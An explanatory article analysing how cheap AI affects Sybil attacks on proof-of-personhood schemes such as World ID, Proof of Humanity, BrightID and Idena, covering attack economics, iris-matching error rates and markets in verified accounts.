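# Sybil attacks on proof-of-personhood schemes as AI makes fake humans cheap

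## What the schemes promise and what cheap AI changes

In a Sybil attack, one party gains undue influence or reward by appearing as many separate participants. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name in or before 2002, after *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman with several personalities. Proof of personhood, a defence against the attack, is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real human who holds no other account in the scheme.

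An online shop might give a $5 credit to each of its first 1,000 customers, requiring only an email address and a code sent by text message to open an account. If one operator buys 600 phone-number verifications, opens 600 accounts and resells what the credits buy, the shop spends $3,000 on one person and has 400 credits left for everyone else. All 600 sign-ups pass the check because each has a working phone number. An online poll fails in the same way, except that the operator wants to change the result and needs only enough accounts to overcome the gap between the two sides.

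### Why somebody has to do the checking

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows why harder online tests alone don't solve this. In the paper, participants know one another only through messages. To check that two identities belong to separate machines, a participant can send both a puzzle at the same time, each so hard that the weakest honest machine can only just finish one before the deadline. An attacker with ten times that machine's power can then pass as ten identities. If the puzzles arrive at different times, the attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number of identities. Vouching has a similar weakness. If five accepted members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who has slipped in five identities can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

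Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to tie each identity to one entity, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that he thought unrealistic. So a service that wants one account per person has to trust someone to check that nobody has more than one.

Maria Borge and colleagues introduced the term "proof of personhood" in 2017, in a paper on cryptocurrencies that would give each person an equal say regardless of computing power. Their method was the pseudonym party, which Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss had published in 2008. People gather in person at a set time, and each leaves with one anonymous token. This resembles Douceur's simultaneous puzzle, but it tests people instead of machines, and it works better because nobody, however rich, can be in two places at once.

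Four later schemes and proposals come up throughout this subject.

- World ID, which the company Tools for Humanity develops, relies on the Orb, a device that photographs a person's face and irises. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, which launched as Worldcoin.
- Proof of Humanity is a public registry on the Ethereum blockchain. Applicants post a video and a deposit, an existing member vouches for them, and anyone may challenge the entry.
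- BrightID asks for neither documents nor biometrics. It judges whether someone is a new person from a graph of who says they know whom.
- Personhood credentials are a proposal that Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out for a digital credential, limited to one per person per issuer, that proves its holder is a person and discloses nothing else. Governments or private bodies could issue them, with or without biometrics.

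### How a personhood credential works

The design has two stages. At enrolment, the issuer (the body that gives out credentials) checks that an applicant is human and has not enrolled before, and the applicant stores the resulting credential on a phone or other device. Later, a service provider (a website or app that wants one account per person) asks for proof. The device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider learns that an enrolled person is signing up, but not which one.

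That leaves the problem of the same person signing up twice. The answer is a service-specific pseudonym, an identifier that stays the same for one person at one service and that nobody can match with that person's identifiers elsewhere. A common way to build one, which the open-source protocol Semaphore uses, goes like this:

1. The device creates a secret number *s* and keeps it. At enrolment the issuer adds to a list a value computed from *s*, from which nobody can work back to *s*.
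2. When the person signs up at service A, the device computes a pseudonym *p* = *H*(*s*, A), where *H* is a one-way function: easy to compute, infeasible to reverse.
3. The device sends *p* with a zero-knowledge proof that *p* comes from the name A and from a secret matching some entry on the list.
4. The service stores *p*. A second attempt with the same credential produces the same *p*, and the service refuses it.

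At service B the device computes *H*(*s*, B), which looks unrelated. The issuer can't compute either pseudonym, since it never saw *s*.

Adler and colleagues reduce all this to two requirements. The first is credential limits: an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. The second is unlinkable pseudonymity: the issuer can't trace what a holder does, and services can't link a holder's accounts, even if issuers and services pool their records. A service needs the first as much as the second. The pseudonym stops one credential from opening two accounts, and does nothing about a person who holds two credentials. With both in place, an anonymous forum can offer one account per holder and can make a ban stick, all without knowing anybody's name. (The limit applies per issuer, so a forum that accepts three issuers may find one person behind three accounts.)

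The cryptography relies on what the issuer established at enrolment and cannot correct the issuer's mistakes. If the issuer enrols an invented person, that person's proofs are as valid as anyone else's, and unlinkability makes the fake harder to detect afterwards. The proof also doesn't show that the person holding the phone is the one who enrolled.

### Two effects of AI

AI helps attackers in two ways that call for different defences.

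Applicants can now forge evidence at enrolment by submitting an AI-generated selfie, video or picture of a document. Adler and colleagues advised standards bodies to reconsider their confidence in selfie-based identity checks for this reason. In August 2024, they argued that personhood credentials would hold up because AI systems could neither convincingly mimic people offline nor bypass state-of-the-art cryptography. AI's inability to mimic people offline protects only issuers whose enrolment includes an offline step, such as appearing in person, and its inability to bypass cryptography needs rechecking for each cryptographic system as AI improves.

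Cheap AI also reduces the labour needed to run fake identities. People used to have to write the posts, answer the messages and keep each invented person's story straight, which Adler and colleagues say limited both the scale and the quality of deception. That limit is now much weaker. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) cites a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Better enrolment checks don't prevent this, because an operator who has somehow obtained 1,000 genuine credentials can now use them all convincingly with software instead of a staff.

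A simple condition puts the two effects together. Suppose an operator runs *N* accounts, each worth *v*. Let *c* be the cheapest way to get one accepted account, *r* the cost of running it, and *F* the fixed cost of the whole operation, such as software and planning. The operator takes in *Nv* and pays *N*(*c* + *r*) + *F*, so the attack pays when

*v* > *c* + *r* + *F*/*N*

In the shop's giveaway, *v* is $5 and *c* is $0.26, the average US price of a phone verification in the Cambridge data. The other numbers are invented for illustration. If, with human labour, each account costs $3 to run and setting up costs $1,000, the operator needs at least 575 accounts to make any profit, so a shop that notices clusters of a few hundred is fairly safe. If AI cuts the running cost to 5 cents and the set-up cost to $100, the break-even point falls to 22 accounts, few enough to hide among ordinary customers.

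If the shop could raise *c* to $6, no number of accounts would pay, even with *r* and *F* at zero. This is why the defence rests on *c*. AI is pushing the other two terms towards nothing, and a service has little say over either. (It does have some say over *v*: a $2 credit attracts fewer attackers than a $5 one.)

Because *c* is the cost of the *cheapest* route to an accepted account, making forgery ten times more expensive gains an issuer little if real people will rent out their verified accounts for a few dollars. Both *v* and *c* can also change as *N* grows. In a poll, accounts are worth nothing until there are enough of them to change the result. Accounts from real people should get more expensive as the most willing sellers run out, but accounts for invented people don't have this limit.

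### What an ordinary fake account costs

For accounts with no proof of personhood behind them, *c* is very low. The best evidence is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, presented in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, December 2025) by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues. The index tracks the daily price of a text-message verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Sellers use "farms" of SIM cards to receive the code a platform sends to a new user, then pass it to the buyer. The team identified seventeen vendors and focused on the ten with the most traffic. The index uses data from four of those ten at any one time.

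The University of Cambridge reports that over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, compared with $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. Telegram ($0.89) and WhatsApp ($1.02) verifications cost much more than those for other platforms, whose worldwide averages ranged from $0.08 for Meta, Grindr and Shopify to $0.12 for Amazon. Vendors keep millions of verifications in stock for the US, the UK, Brazil and Canada, so supply is not an obstacle either.

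These list prices somewhat understate the cost. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from the kind of SIM. Platforms block many virtual numbers, while a physical SIM looks like any customer's. If a buyer has to pay for failures too, a 26-cent verification comes to about $1.24 at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one, both far below the shop's $5.

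The price gap between countries is the most useful finding for a defender. A verification costs about nineteen times as much in Japan as in the US, and the researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to SIM costs and photo-ID rules. A comparison of countries can't prove that the rules caused the high prices, but it is consistent with the idea that *c* rises when each account needs something physical and scarce. At the Japanese price, the operator in the giveaway would have seven cents per account left for all other costs.

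Prices also reflect demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where a visible phone number shows which country an account comes from. The team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can be used in another.

Dek points out that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost on the popular ones and profit from the rest. Personhood credentials share this weakness. An operator who obtains one can open one account at each service that accepts it, and unlinkable pseudonyms prevent the services from telling that the accounts share a credential. If a credential costs $20 and works at forty services, each account costs 50 cents.

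The index covers only the price of verification, the first step, and doesn't measure how many fake accounts are active. Adler and colleagues asked in 2024 for standard methods of measuring that number on the large platforms. The price data also end in July 2025, so they are over a year old.

### How widely people use World ID

World ID is the scheme service operators are most likely to hear about. In July 2026 its foundation said that more than 39 million people had joined the network and more than 18 million of them had completed an Orb scan, according to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026). The second figure is the relevant one for limiting each person to one account. It was 10 million in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. Eighteen million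 is still roughly one person in 450 worldwide, and they are unevenly spread. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (April 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of about 1.1 million in North America, so a US service that required an Orb scan would turn away nearly all its customers.

The foundation also counts more than 475 million proofs since launch. Even if Orb-verified people made all of them, that averages about 26 each over three years.

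A service that accepts World ID also has to choose which check it accepts. Axios lists three levels: a selfie, a government document and the Orb. The company's app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, and anyone can use it for a quick phone check called Proof of Presence. But EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that Proof of Human, the credential that shows someone is a *unique* person, still requires an Orb. A shop that accepted only the phone check would therefore not get the one-per-person guarantee.

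On 18 October 2026 World launched a package for banks and financial firms, and its Zoom feature, in limited testing since April, became generally available to Zoom's enterprise customers. The feature compares the image the Orb captured, a live selfie and frames from the video call. If they match, a badge appears on the participant's picture, and one check lasts 24 hours by default, or up to 30 days if the employer prefers (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). This defends against deepfake impersonation by checking whether the face on the call belongs to the person who enrolled. It doesn't count how many accounts anyone has, so a successful launch on Zoom would be little evidence of how well World ID resists Sybil attacks.

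Accounts differ on how far the banking launch has progressed. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that several large financial companies, including Bain Capital and VanEck Funds, are "adopting" the technology. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, calls the same firms design partners and notes that World named no bank using the product. Abrams's description is safer to plan around, particularly since some of the partners have a stake in World's success. Torpey found that Bain Capital's crypto arm and Pantera Capital, another design partner, had both bought World's cryptocurrency.

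## Checking that each applicant is a real and new person

At enrolment, an issuer has to check that each applicant is human and has not enrolled before. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) describes evidence that would establish both, because it would be easy for a human to produce but hard for AI, and easy to produce once but hard to produce twice. Most checks are much better at establishing one than the other. A half-hour video call might convince an interviewer that an applicant is human without showing whether they enrolled last week under another name. A scheme called Idena uses online puzzles, which become less useful as AI learns to solve them.

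### The Orb and the iris code

When someone applies for an Orb-verified World ID, the Orb photographs their irises and its software converts the images into an iris code, a string of bits describing the iris's texture. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of an older chapter of World's white paper, explains the traditional method. Filters measure the pattern of light and dark at many points on the iris. At each point, the software uses two bits to record which quarter of the light-dark cycle the pattern has reached, and ignores the pattern's strength. Lighting and focus change the strength a good deal but barely affect the position in the cycle, so two photographs of the same iris give similar codes.

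To compare two codes, a computer calculates the share of bits that differ. Codes from unrelated irises differ in about half their bits. In the white paper's demonstration, adding enough noise to make an iris unrecognisable to the human eye changed less than 20% of the bits in its code. The operator picks a threshold between these two levels and treats any two codes that differ by less as coming from the same eye.

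The comparison takes place on a server because each new code must be checked against every earlier one. Tools for Humanity ran that server itself at the time of WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, another chapter of the same white paper. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) describes a way to check millions of codes privately, in which several parties each hold a meaningless-looking piece of every code and do the comparison together. If no earlier code matches, the new one is added to the list and the applicant gets a World ID.

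### How often duplicate checks go wrong

Such a system can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled and turns an honest person away. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise someone who has enrolled before and issues them a second credential.

Let *f* be the chance of a false match in one comparison and *n* the number of people enrolled. A newcomer gets in only if all *n* comparisons come out right, so the chance of a wrongful rejection is

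1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 20 million people enrolled, slightly more than World had in July 2026, a new applicant's chance of a false match is about 2% if *f* is one in a billion and 0.002% if *f* is one in a trillion. Error rates that are fine for unlocking a phone are far too high here, because a phone compares its user with only one or a few stored records. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) calculates that if one iris comparison in 100,000 gives a false match, a newcomer to Aadhaar, India's identity programme, should expect 10,000 false matches among a billion people. Aadhaar therefore scans both irises and all ten fingerprints, and flags a duplicate only when enough of them match.

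World can compare both of an applicant's irises. If a match on *either* eye counts, the false-match rate roughly doubles, but a repeat applicant escapes only if the system misses both eyes. If *both* eyes have to match, the false-match rate falls to *f*², but a repeat applicant gets through if the system misses either one. The white paper gives three sets of single-eye error rates: those reported by John Daugman, a pioneer of iris recognition; those of a leading NEC algorithm; and the project's own early, conservative guess. Applied to 20 million people, these rates give the following results.

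| Error rates used (false match; missed match) | Rule | Honest newcomer rejected | Repeat applicant missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman (1.1 in 10 million; 0.014%) | either eye | 99% | 1 in 51 million |
| | both eyes | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 3,600 |
| NEC (1 in 100 million; 4.5%) | either eye | 33% | 1 in 490 |
| | both eyes | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 11 |
| Early guess (1 in a million; 0.5%) | either eye | nearly 100% | 1 in 40,000 |
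| | both eyes | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100 |

The table treats the two eyes' errors as independent. This is doubtful for missed matches, because half-closed lids or a blurred photograph can spoil the images of both eyes at once. The both-eyes rule is therefore somewhat better at catching repeats than the table shows, and the either-eye rule is worse.

WorldDAO concludes that the either-eye rule breaks down at a few million users and that a scheme for billions has to require both eyes to match. Requiring both wrongly rejects fewer honest people, but it also lets more people enrol twice. The white paper put the performance of World's own algorithm close to Daugman's figures, "depending on the exact choice" of the missed-match rate. Unfortunately, that is the rate a service most needs to know. If a thousand people each tried to enrol again, they would get less than one extra credential between them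 at a rate of 1 in 3,600, but about 90 at 1 in 11.

Independent figures are inconclusive. In tests by the US standards agency NIST, the best one-to-one matcher missed about 1 true match in 175 when its false-match rate was 1 in 100,000. In Identity Week's *Interview John Daugman*, Daugman cites a false-match rate of 1 in 40 billion, which NIST found in 1.2 trillion comparisons with the threshold at 28% of bits differing. At that rate, a scheme with 20 million people enrolled would wrongly reject only 0.05% of newcomers, even if it compared only one eye. Much of the gap between the two false-match rates may come from the threshold, because a stricter one produces fewer false matches and more missed ones. A false-match rate without the missed-match rate is therefore little help in judging how well a scheme resists duplicates.

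The chance of missing a repeat applicant stays the same as enrolment grows, since only the applicant's own earlier record could expose them. But the total number of honest people rejected grows with the square of enrolment. While rejections remain rare, the total is roughly *fn*²/2, where *n* is the number of people enrolled and *f* is the chance that a comparison wrongly matches two different people. If *f* is one in a trillion, about 200 honest people will have been rejected by the time 20 million have enrolled, and about 500,000 by the time a billion have.

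### Fake eyes and compromised Orbs

Accuracy tests of this kind measure accidental errors among people who aren't trying to fool the camera. An attacker can present an iris that isn't theirs. Ford notes that hackers have made contact lenses with iris patterns, and that such fakes regularly fool even advanced recognisers with liveness detection, which checks that the eye or finger belongs to a living person.

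The duplicate check doesn't stop invented irises. An invented iris belongs to nobody on the list, so it passes with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, the same as an honest newcomer's. At *f* = 10⁻¹², 99.998% of invented irises would get past a list of 20 million. Only the Orb checks whether the eye is real, so World built it with extra sensors instead of relying on phone cameras.

A compromised Orb is worse, because whoever controls it may be able to submit codes without an eye in front of the camera. Ford points out that engineers regularly generate plausible synthetic biometric records to test their systems, and doubts that any hardware could withstand a determined attacker with physical control of it. This risk matters more as the devices spread, and Torpey reports that World is offering to put Orbs in client companies' offices.

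World acknowledges in its white paper, in the copy that WorldDAO hosts, that people could create World IDs illegitimately. It suggests publishing data about each Orb's activity so that outsiders can spot unusual Orbs and send auditors. Auditors could also compare the enrolments an Orb reports with the number of people who turned up. These checks should catch an Orb that reports 5,000 enrolments in a day, but they would be much less likely to catch one that adds three invented people to fifty real ones each day, which would still produce over a thousand fakes a year.

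Trail of Bits (2023), a security firm, reviewed the Orb's software for six weeks and found 12 issues. Tools for Humanity fixed the only high-severity issue, a memory-safety fault in the barcode-reading library ZBar, but at least one lesser issue remained unresolved. The review is now three years old, and a software review doesn't test whether the sensors can distinguish a patterned lens from an eye.

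### Proof of Humanity's video, deposit and jury

Proof of Humanity requires no special hardware, but applicants must submit a video and a deposit, and a member must vouch for them. In the video, the applicant shows their Ethereum address and declares that they are human and not already on the registry. Anyone who thinks the entry is a duplicate or a fake can challenge it within a fixed period. Disputes go to Kleros, an online court that picks jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens and rewards those who vote with the majority. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger gets a reward and the applicant loses the deposit.

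The registry catches duplicates by paying people to find them, which works only while checking is profitable. Suppose a successful challenge earns $100 and checking an entry against all the others costs $1 of somebody's time. Checking is then profitable as long as more than 1 entry in 100 is bad. Below that rate, challengers lose money and stop, so the registry could settle at around 1% bad entries. AI helps the defender here, because if face-matching software cuts the cost of a check to one cent, checking stays profitable until bad entries fall to 1 in 10,000.

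Face matching can't detect an invented person, because their face appears nowhere else. A challenger then has to persuade jurors that the person in the video doesn't exist. Adler and colleagues list selfie checks and even live video calls among the methods that often fail against highly capable AI. A recorded video is easier to forge than a live call because the forger can keep trying until the result looks right.

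The deposit still makes forgery expensive if jurors are good at spotting fakes. Let *D* be the deposit and *q* the chance that a challenge succeeds against a fake. On average, the attacker loses *qD* per attempt and needs 1/(1 − *q*) attempts to get one fake accepted, so each accepted fake costs *qD*/(1 − *q*) in lost deposits. With a $100 deposit, that is $400 if challengers catch four fakes in five, but only $25 if they catch one in five. Better deepfakes lower *q*, and if the deposit is raised to compensate, every honest applicant must pay the higher amount too.

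Vouching slows an attacker down because the registry can remove members who vouched for a fake. But as Douceur showed, a fake that stays in the registry can vouch for others. Vouching is strong evidence only when the voucher has met the applicant in person, and a signed message on a blockchain doesn't prove that they met.

### BrightID's web of acquaintances

On BrightID, two people who know each other both sign a record of the connection, and the software analyses the resulting graph. An attacker can create a thousand fakes and easily connect them to one another, but must persuade real people to connect with them. The fakes therefore tend to form a dense cluster with few links to everyone else.

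BrightID's original design used a ranking method called SybilRank to find such clusters. It gives some trust to members known to be genuine. At each step, members pass their trust on to their contacts in equal shares, and the process stops after a few steps. Suppose 10,000 real members have 20 connections each, while 1,000 fakes have 50 links to real members between them. Once trust has spread, a real member holds about one unit and passes about 0.05 units along each connection, so the 50 links carry at most 2.5 units a step to the fakes. After ten steps the fakes hold no more than 25 units, or 0.025 each. To match the trust of real members, they would need at least 2,000 links.

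The method thus depends on links to real people being hard for an attacker to form. Chatbots that can hold a friendly conversation for weeks make this easier, at least where members accept connections from people they've met only online.

Even without AI, the social graph is poor at catching someone who wants just two or three identities. Ford argues that a person can build each identity among a separate set of real acquaintances. All the links are genuine, so no identity belongs to a suspicious cluster, and no acquaintance sees more than one.

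Aura, a newer BrightID method first released for testing in 2023, partly addresses this. Volunteer reviewers, called players, verify people they know. A player can ask an applicant to connect to particular acquaintances, in case one of them knows the applicant under another BrightID. Other participants, called managers, can cut off a suspicious region of the graph, so SybilRank has to analyse only the managers. If 1% of users took part in Aura and 1% of those were managers, a system with ten billion users would need a graph of only a million managers. Aura's developers also planned a way for players to compare details such as phone numbers privately, which would catch a double identity only if the person used the same details for both. Aura depends heavily on a small group of reviewers, and an operator who gets fakes accepted as managers gains far more than a few ordinary accounts.

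### Passports and other documents

An issuer could instead rely on checks that a government has already made. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer a credential to every holder of a tax identification number, or build one on top of digital driver's licences. A private issuer gets stronger evidence from a passport's chip than from a picture of the passport, because AI can produce such a picture from scratch. The chip holds the owner's details and photograph with the issuing state's digital signature, and an attacker can't alter the details without invalidating the signature.

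A valid chip shows that a state issued the passport but not who is holding it, so issuers often compare the stored photograph with a selfie. That brings back the weakness the chip was meant to avoid, because an attacker with somebody else's passport can generate a moving face that matches the photograph. Checking the face in person, or on a device the issuer controls, is much safer.

Duplicates are hard to catch. An issuer that records passport numbers will count someone who renews their passport as a new person, and a dual citizen can enrol once with each nationality. Ford raises a more basic problem: one documented history doesn't prove that a person has no other. A fraudster building a false identity often needs to deceive or bribe only one official, because later documents rely on earlier ones and repeat the error. This kind of fraud predates AI and is slower and riskier than generating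 videos, but a genuine passport in an invented name will pass every check on the chip.

### Meeting in person

Pseudonym parties use neither documents nor biometrics. In Ford's version for a few hundred people, attendees gather in an enclosed lobby before a deadline. Organisers then close the entrances, and people leave one at a time, each having one digital token scanned, and can't go back in. The organisers publish the list of tokens, and anyone who was there can check that its length matches the number of people in the lobby. The tokens are valid until the next event.

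If several events take place on the same day, a person could still collect two tokens unless all the events close their doors at the same moment. In a worldwide network, that moment would fall in the middle of the night in some places. Ford considers splitting the world into three regions with separate deadlines, and accepts that a few determined people near the borders would collect a token on each side.

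Dishonest organisers could use AI to fake an entire in-person event, even though AI can't add physical attendees to a real one. They could publish a list of 500 tokens with deepfake footage of 500 people who never met. Ford proposes a secret lottery that sends regular attendees from other places to watch. The organisers would have to bribe or fool every witness who turned up. If the lottery sent witnesses to only one event in ten, organisers who faked an event every month would have a 72% chance of encountering one within a year.

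Ford judges parties to be the only approach that clearly satisfies all four of his goals: inclusion, equality, security and privacy. His ranking should be discounted somewhat because he co-invented the idea and chose the goals, and he calls the comparison "subjective in many ways". Parties still have the most convincing argument against duplicates of any scheme, because it relies on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once, not on the accuracy of a sensor. It is difficult to get enough people to turn up repeatedly and on time. Ford would let people who have to work register as absentees if they have witnesses and agree to location tracking during the event, but that reintroduces the kind of digital evidence the party was supposed to replace.

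### What AI still can't do

Adler and colleagues' claim that AI can't pass as a person offline is still true in the sense that software can't walk into a hall and collect a token. But an attacker can send a real person wearing contact lenses with AI-generated iris patterns.

Every offline check also ends with a person or a device making a digital record. The Orb sends a code, the official adds an entry to a database, and the organisers publish a list and some video. Someone who controls that step can skip the physical event and forge the record, a task AI does well. When Adler and colleagues wrote that personhood credentials are "not forgeable by AI systems", they assumed an honest issuer with sound equipment.

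Their other claim, about cryptography, depends on no human or AI knowing an efficient way to solve certain hard problems, such as factoring very large numbers. People had found no such method by 2024, but that doesn't prove none exists, and one discovered by an AI system would do as much damage as one discovered by a mathematician.

A faster way to factor numbers wouldn't necessarily affect every scheme. Semaphore's proofs use elliptic curves, which rely on a different mathematical problem, and so do the signatures on Ethereum, where Proof of Humanity keeps its registry. Passport checks could be affected, because many states sign the chips with RSA, a widely used system that depends on factoring being hard. An issuer that reads chips from many countries may be accepting some with old, short RSA keys, which are the easiest to break.

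A break in the proof system would do more damage than any fake applicant. An attacker who could forge proofs could create as many pseudonyms as they liked without enrolling, and services would accept each one as a separate person. Because the scheme is unlinkable, the issuer couldn't identify the false ones afterwards. A service choosing an issuer should therefore ask whether the issuer can replace its cryptography without making everyone enrol again.

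## Keeping a verified account with the person who earned it

Even if an issuer enrols only real people and never enrols anyone twice, an operator can still get 1,000 accounts by paying 1,000 people for theirs. Services would receive the same proofs as before the sale. In credential transfer, someone other than the enrolled person uses a credential after buying, renting, borrowing or stealing it. In one form, called puppeteering, real people keep passing the human checks while an operator controls their accounts.

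AI cuts operators' other costs, so they can afford to pay more for each verified account. An operator who claims the shop's $5 giveaway with 1,000 accounts collects $5,000. If human labour costs $3 an account and set-up costs $1,000, the operator breaks even paying $1 for each account. If AI cuts those costs to 5 cents and $100, the break-even price rises to $4.85, and more people will hand over an account at that price.

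### Idena's puzzles and locked stakes

The best-documented case is Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers its history up to May 2022.

Every one to three weeks, all participants had to go online at the same moment and solve six puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed the same photographs in different orders, only one of which told a story. The simultaneous start limited each person to two accounts, or very rarely three, according to anecdotal estimates. Each account that passed the test earned tokens and could earn more by running a node, a computer that helps maintain the blockchain.

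Idena deterred sales by locking 20% of an account's earnings as a stake. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw the stake, but doing so ended the account's verified status. A seller can't prove they have deleted their copy of a key, so a buyer had to expect the seller to take the stake and destroy the account straight after the sale. A buyer would also have to pass the puzzles every few weeks.

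Operators got round this by hiring people. Within 18 months Idena had more than 6,000 accounts, and groups of them were sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. The money then went to exchanges and never came back. Altered versions of Idena's software hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about more than 500 people who would take part or recruit others for pay in local currency. The stake didn't prevent this, because workers who had never held the key couldn't withdraw anything.

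Ohlhaver and colleagues count about 15 minutes of work per round, including set-up, and estimate the median Indonesian wage at $0.72 an hour. At that wage, each account cost an operator $0.18 in labour per round, against a median reward of $14. An operator with 500 workers would keep about $6,900 a round before other costs. Even the lowest reward, $1.60, was almost nine times the labour cost. The paper's introduction allows 30 minutes, which would raise the labour cost to $0.36. The amount operators actually paid is unknown, but they could have paid several times the local wage and still made a large profit.

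Idena added watermarks to the puzzle sessions in December 2020, partly to alert participants who didn't know what they were taking part in, but the pools kept growing. A warning achieves little if workers can't read it or don't care, and an operator can easily replace the few who care.

In March 2021 Idena tried to get the pools to operate openly, since expelling the known ones would only have encouraged operators to hide better. A new delegation rule let many accounts join one pool and share a single node, so participants could leave the technical work to an operator without giving up their private keys. In return, the pool got one vote however many accounts it had. The operator received the 80% of earnings that did not go into the stake, and could also close a member's account and take the stake.

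The rule also made pools cheaper to run. Suppose that each round an account earns *R* and costs *t* in labour, and a node costs *n*. The rule raised the profit of a pool of *a* accounts from *a*(*R* − *t* − *n*) to *a*(*R* − *t*) − *n*, so a pool of 500 accounts saved the cost of 499 nodes.

Between June 2021 and May 2022, solo accounts fell from 62% to 27% of the network, while pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%. By then these larger pools collected 70% of the rewards but had only 2.4% of the votes, while solo accounts had 89% of the votes. Delegation had protected the voting but concentrated rewards further. It would probably have protected the voting less well if operators had wanted votes more than money, because an account outside any declared pool still had its own vote.

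### Who controlled the pools

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts for signs that one party held the members' private keys. Accounts in the same pool joined or closed simultaneously or one right after another. Many gave the operator earnings from before they joined, when the operator had not yet done anything for them. When an account closed, its stake went to the operator. All 31 pools fitted this pattern, with minor exceptions.

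Transfers between the 31 pools suggested that some shared an operator, which reduced the count to 23 entities. In May 2022 these entities held at least 40% of Idena's accounts and controlled about 48% of the rewards. Three of them held 19% of the accounts and controlled 24% of the rewards.

Some operators said they were providing a service to willing customers. That is possible, since running a node day and night and converting tokens into local money is a nuisance, and people might let someone they trusted handle it all, including the private key. An observer can't tell such an arrangement from exploitation by looking at transactions alone.

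The authors reply that after March 2021 nobody needed to give up a key to get help. An honest business managing thousands of people's accounts should also have left some advertising and a few complaints from customers, but the authors knew of neither. The complaints they did see came from operators who said participants had "stolen" funds. Two operators with about 14% of all accounts, one in Russia and one in Indonesia, confirmed paying people to do the sessions. An Egyptian operator shared footage of children taking part.

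The evidence that a few operators controlled the accounts is strong, but the evidence on whether the workers understood what they were giving up is weaker. Workers content with their pay would also have stayed silent, and the authors didn't search the community's channels systematically. This hardly matters to a service, because an operator gets the same number of accounts from five hundred workers whether they were willing or deceived.

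Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman both hold its tokens. Ohlhaver holds none and took no payment for the paper. Founders seldom gain from reporting that their own network failed, so these ties make the main finding more credible. The paper's claims that the puzzles kept bots out and that the stake discouraged sales deserve more caution.

The puzzles are unlikely to keep bots out now. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (2025) tested AI models on them and found that the best open model got 75.5% right, while people got 95.3%. In a session of six puzzles, that is about 4.5 correct answers for the model and 5.7 for a person. Models have improved a lot since that test in April 2025, so it is safest to assume that current ones can pass. An operator could then do without the workers. Starting everyone at the same moment wouldn't help either, since software can take part in any number of sessions at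 once.

### The market in World IDs

World's version of this problem came to light in May 2023, before its token launched. People in China, where they couldn't sign up, were reportedly buying sign-ups from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. World said that sellers had enrolled and that the ID was "then delivered to a third party's World App", according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). The company stressed in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data* that buyers got working IDs, not iris scans. The Orb may have worked correctly each time, scanning a real person who hadn't enrolled before.

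World put the number at "a few hundred instances", or roughly two in every 10,000 of its 1.7 million sign-ups, though this includes only the cases it noticed. It changed the in-person sign-up process and replaced static QR codes with dynamic ones. A buyer can send someone a picture of a static code from their app, but a code that keeps changing is harder to pass on. Neither change stops people from enrolling on their own phones and selling the account later.

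In 2026, crypto investigator ZachXBT posted a screenshot of accounts offered at a much lower price, from $0.50 each, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT сompares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. The post dates from about 28 April, when Basu (2026) reported it in *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*. At that price, 10,000 accounts would cost $5,000.

Traders Union calls the accounts "verified" but does not say they were Orb-verified. More than half of World's members have not completed an Orb scan. If these accounts belonged to such members, the listing cannot be used to estimate the price of an account that is supposed to be limited to one per person.

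An asking price also doesn't show that the account works or will still work next week. If only 21% worked, as with the worse vendor in the Cambridge team's Facebook test, $5,000 would buy 2,100 working accounts at $2.38 each. The drop from $30 to 50 cents doesn't show that people have become more willing to sell, either. Buyers in 2023 were hoping for a share of a token that hadn't launched, so they may have been paying for something different.

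The screenshot is therefore evidence that sellers advertise World accounts cheaply, but the advertised prices are a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay for an Orb-verified one. An issuer could get a better estimate by buying a sample of accounts and testing how many still pass an Orb-level check a month later.

Ohlhaver and colleagues warn against taking an open market in accounts as a sign that a scheme has advanced protections. Idena's operators began hiring people after the stake made buying accounts risky. A scheme where accounts sell openly may not have reached that stage, and a crackdown on sales could lead operators to hire people there too.

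### Making a transferred account less useful

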